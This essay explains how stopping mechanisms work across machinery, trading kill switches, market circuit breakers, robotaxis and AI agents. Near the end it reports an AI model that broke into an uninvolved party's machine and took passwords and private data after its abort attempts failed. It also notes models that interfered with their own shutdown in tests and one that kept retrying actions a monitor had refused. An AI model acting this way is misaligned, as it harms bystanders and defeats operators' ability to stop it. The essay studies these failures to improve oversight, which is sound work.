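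5. *Restart.* Someone decides when and how it may continue.

If each of the five steps works 95% of the time and failures are independent, the stop works 77% of the time. If the signal gets through only half the time, the stop works 41% of the time, and perfecting the other four steps would raise that only to 50%. An operator should therefore find the weakest step first. At Knight Capital it was the trigger, because the firm had no guidance on when to disconnect its router, and in the OpenClaw mailbox case it was the signal.

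### Three ways to stop a machine

Engineers have long distinguished between kinds of stop. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), the standard known as IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines. It has three stop categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* describes briefly:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts at once.
- Category 1 uses the power to brake the machine, then cuts it.
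- Category 2 brakes the machine and leaves the power on.

In a category 0 stop, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps to its path while it slows, which is better if it is reaching between two posts. But if the control system is faulty, it may not steer the arm correctly, so a category 0 stop, which cuts the power, is better.

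The right category also depends on what the machine is holding or doing. An electromagnet carrying a steel plate drops it when the power is cut. A heavy saw blade may keep spinning for many seconds after a power cut, though its motor could brake it sooner if it still had power. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for American workplace inspectors, warns that springs, capacitors and pressurised cylinders store energy, and that an arm can drop on a worker when a hydraulic line loses pressure.

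According to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL, an emergency stop must override every other function and must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment. A category 2 stop leaves the machine able to move again, and wenglor's *Stop Category* explains that operators may not use it to shut down a machine in case of danger.

A factory also must not rely mainly on the emergency stop button. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* calls it a complementary measure and no substitute for safeguarding. OSHA says safer design or physical safeguards should come first wherever the risk is medium or higher. A fence around a robot protects people even if nobody notices a problem.

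### Equivalents for software agents

Suppose an agent is moving 200 conference guests to a new hotel. For each guest it cancels the old room and then books a new one. The operator discovers that the dates are wrong just after the agent has cancelled guest 80's old room.

| Type of stop | Closest machine category | Result for guest 80 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the agent's credentials | 0 | No room | Sessions already open may work until they expire |
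| Finish the current transaction, then revoke | 1 | A room on the wrong dates | The agent has to act once more, and may do it badly |
| Freeze the agent with its access intact | 2 | No room until someone acts | The agent may resume by mistake |
| Roll back | None | The old room, if it is still free | The old hotel may have sold it |

Here the operator should probably let the agent finish with guest 80, then revoke its access and have a person correct the dates. If the agent were emailing customers' medical records to strangers, the operator should revoke its credentials at once, because finishing the current message would do more harm. Rolling back should come after one of the other stops. Otherwise the agent may find the restored bookings and cancel them again.

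A software agent can also leave processes running elsewhere. Revoking one password does not stop a copy that uses another, or a job the agent scheduled on a different server. An operator who wants to stop the agent completely therefore needs a list of everything it can act through.

### Kill switches in trading

The law on stopping software is most detailed for trading. In the United States, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, covers brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their systems must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be errors, and brokers must control those limits themselves rather than leave them to customers. According to the SEC, Knight Capital broke this rule. The required checks block bad orders before they reach the exchange, so they don't depend on someone reacting in time, as a stop button does.

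Since 2018, European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. A firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from, so that it can stop one program and leave the rest running. Venues must have their own kill function, partly because a firm may be technically unable to cancel its orders.

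Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, and it can add risk. If a firm has bought shares and is halfway through selling futures to offset them, cancelling the remaining orders leaves half the shares unhedged. There is little public evidence on how often firms use these functions or how often the functions fail.

### What circuit breakers do to prices

Much more is known about pauses that apply to everyone. Since 2013 American exchanges have used a system called limit up-limit down. It sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, typically 5% either way for large companies. If that average is $100, nobody may trade below $95 or above $105, and if the price stays stuck at one edge for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

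Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, studied the pauses for individual shares that American exchanges introduced after the 2010 crash. The pauses tended to break a price trend and helped traders find a new price, but volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose afterwards. A pause may protect people from trading at an absurd price while making trading more expensive for everyone over the next few minutes.

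Pausing shares one at a time can also cause other prices to fall. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds on 24 August 2015, an average of nearly three each. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares, and when some of them are paused, traders can't tell what the basket is worth. Many then stop bidding for the fund, so its price falls too. In 2010, many individual shares likewise kept falling after the five-second pause in E-minis.

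A market-wide breaker avoids that problem by pausing all American share trading at once, for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. It did so four times in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm, but its members had an interest in the system they were judging. The market also behaved differently after different halts. The index ended 18 March about 5% down, a smaller loss than when trading stopped, but it ended 16 March about 12% down. These figures don't show how either day would have ended without the halt.

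### Selling before the halt

The main argument against circuit breakers is that they can push the price towards the limit, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose the index is down 4.5%, a halt at 5% would last all day, and a trader needs cash by evening. Waiting will gain the trader 0.5% if the market stays open and lose 3% if it closes. Selling now is better once the chance of a halt exceeds 0.5 / 3.5, or about 14%. Each such sale lowers the price, which raises the chance of a halt for everyone else.

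Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, using a full mathematical model in which the breaker makes prices more volatile near the threshold and so more likely to reach it. The evidence from real markets is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that share prices in Taiwan accelerated as they neared the daily upper limit, but found only weak evidence of acceleration near the lower limit. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into a short auction, so traders had less reason to fear being locked in.

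China's experience looks like an extreme case of the magnet effect. A breaker introduced in January 2016 paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on 4 January, the breaker's first day, and again on 7 January, when the trading day lasted less than half an hour, including the pause. The regulator withdrew the breaker that evening, saying that its drawbacks had outweighed its benefits.

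The two limits were only two points apart, so anyone who wanted to sell after the first pause had good reason to hurry. But investors were also worried about a weakening currency and about the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The breaker probably made the falls faster, but four days of trading can't show how far prices would have fallen without it.

### A robotaxi that moved too soon

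The choice of a safe state matters as much on the road. On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from investigators' reports. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again with her underneath.

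The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull the car over out of traffic after some collisions. The car dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. It stopped early only because the software detected the wheels slipping. The software never detected that someone was trapped.

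The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, not necessarily the one with the lowest risk. Here the car had already stopped in a better state and then left it, so restarting was also a mistake. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without at least an override from the remote staff, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also recommends waiting for remote confirmation.

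Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers all 950 copies of the software and describes an update that would have kept the car still. The company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, that would mean one such collision every three and a half months to three years.

### Robotaxis that waited too long

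Waiting for remote confirmation caused trouble in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

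In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops were ordinary traffic delays, so the total overstates the effect of the backlog.

A simple model shows how such a backlog can arise. Let *N* be the number of cars, μ the number of requests that staff can answer per minute, and τ the minutes a car drives between requests. Once requests outrun the staff, the average wait in minutes settles at about

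W = N/μ − τ

A procedure that makes cars wait for staff to answer their requests can work in smaller outages but fail as the fleet grows. In an invented example, staff can answer 40 requests a minute for a fleet of 800 cars. On a normal day each car sends a request once every two hours, and no queue forms. In a blackout each car sends one after every ten minutes of driving. Staff can answer each car only once every 20 minutes (800/40), so each car waits ten minutes for an answer, and half the fleet is standing still at any moment. With 400 cars there would be no lasting queue, while with 1,600 the wait would be 30 minutes.

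The city reports more serious problems than Waymo does. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders and were on hold for most of the call time. Waymo says it knew of two cases in which first responders had to move its cars, while the city documented at least four. Waymo also says its cars had no notable problems in the first hours of the outage, but at about 2:20 p.m. firefighters had to move one at the substation where the outage began.

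Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its taxi service at 5:55 p.m. The suspension stopped new rides, but the cars already out still had to park or return to a depot. SFMTA concedes that its records were not meant to measure the effect of driverless cars, and that the power cut alone would have caused considerable disruption. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a city hearing and agreed that companies rely too much on first responders to move disabled cars.

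The same rules can cover both the Cruise and Waymo cases. A car hitting a person is a rare, isolated event, so a remote worker can look at it closely, and it is better for the car to wait a minute than to move. During a blackout, hundreds of cars need the same answer at once, so one decision can cover the whole area. Waymo now marks blackout areas for its cars, which should reduce requests, and an internal alert warns staff when requests surge. If an earthquake cut communications as well as power, the cars would need a way to leave the road without asking anyone.

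### An agent that could not give up

A language-model agent may try to stop and fail. Anthropic reports that in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own hacking test impossible by giving its target the same network address as another machine, which put the target out of reach. The model recognised this and entered the command to abort, but the command failed because of the misconfiguration, as did seven later attempts to give up.

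Between attempts to stop, the model kept looking for a solution. It broke into an uninvolved third party's machine, collected passwords, changed system settings and read one person's private information. The only stop that worked was a budget limit, which ended the session when the model had used up its allowance of text. Anthropic considers this model less worrying than the others in its investigation because it had tried to stop, but the model did not question whether it was authorised to attack the machines.

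Bouke would record separately whether a model was willing to stop and whether it did. An evaluation based only on the outcome would count this model as one that never stopped, and its developers might retrain it when the abort command needed repair.

Some language models have interfered with their own shutdown in laboratory tests. A stop that cuts off the agent's access from outside is therefore safer than one that needs the agent's cooperation.

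### Refusing an action or ending the session

Even a control outside the agent may block one action without stopping the agent. Anthropic replayed three of its recorded attacks through the monitor from its coding agent's auto mode, which blocks an action it classifies as dangerous and lets the agent choose another.

| Model | Share of actions the monitor would have refused | What the model did after a refusal in limited replays |
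|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried a similar action and met another refusal |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the real company |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack |

The 7% may be so low because the monitor had instructions to allow this kind of exercise and the attack looked like one. The separate monitors on Anthropic's public models flagged more than 40% of the turns in each attack, and they end a session after flagging a single turn.

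Even a weak monitor is effective against a long attack if it ends the session when it flags an action. A monitor with an independent 7% chance of flagging each harmful action has a 97% chance of flagging at least one in an attack of 50. If it only refused the actions it flagged, about 46 of the 50 would get through. But false alarms also add up. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 would end 63% of honest sessions that last 1,000 actions. For that reason, Anthropic uses neither kind of monitor in its hacking tests. Its coding agent compromises by asking the user after three refusals in a row.

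### What has been tested

The best evidence on stopping mechanisms comes from machinery, because engineers can stop a machine repeatedly and time it. If a robot arm takes half a second to stop and a person's hand approaches at 1.6 metres a second, the sensor that triggers the stop has to be at least 0.8 metres from the danger. A later test will show whether worn brakes have made that distance too short.

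Researchers study stock market circuit breakers through natural experiments, because they can't crash a market to test one. Exchanges change their rules on known dates, sometimes for only some of their shares, so researchers can compare shares with and without the rule. This works fairly well for halts in single shares and poorly for market-wide halts, which are rare.

The evidence on how well stopping mechanisms work for AI agents is mostly anecdotes, plus replays that the developers run themselves. Researchers appear to have published no measured tests of how reliably kill switches stop language-model agents in everyday use. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's set-up matters as well as its model, so a test of one product would be weak evidence about another.

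Operators can run their own stop drills on a copy of the real system. They should start as many agents as they normally use, trigger the stop without warning, and record the time until the last action that has any effect. If 60 drills all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. It takes about 300 drills, all successful, to rule out a rate above 1% with similar confidence.

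Some drills should deliberately stop the hotel agent between cancelling one room and booking the next. If the agent spends 2% of its time between those steps, 60 drills at random moments have a 30% chance of never testing a stop there.
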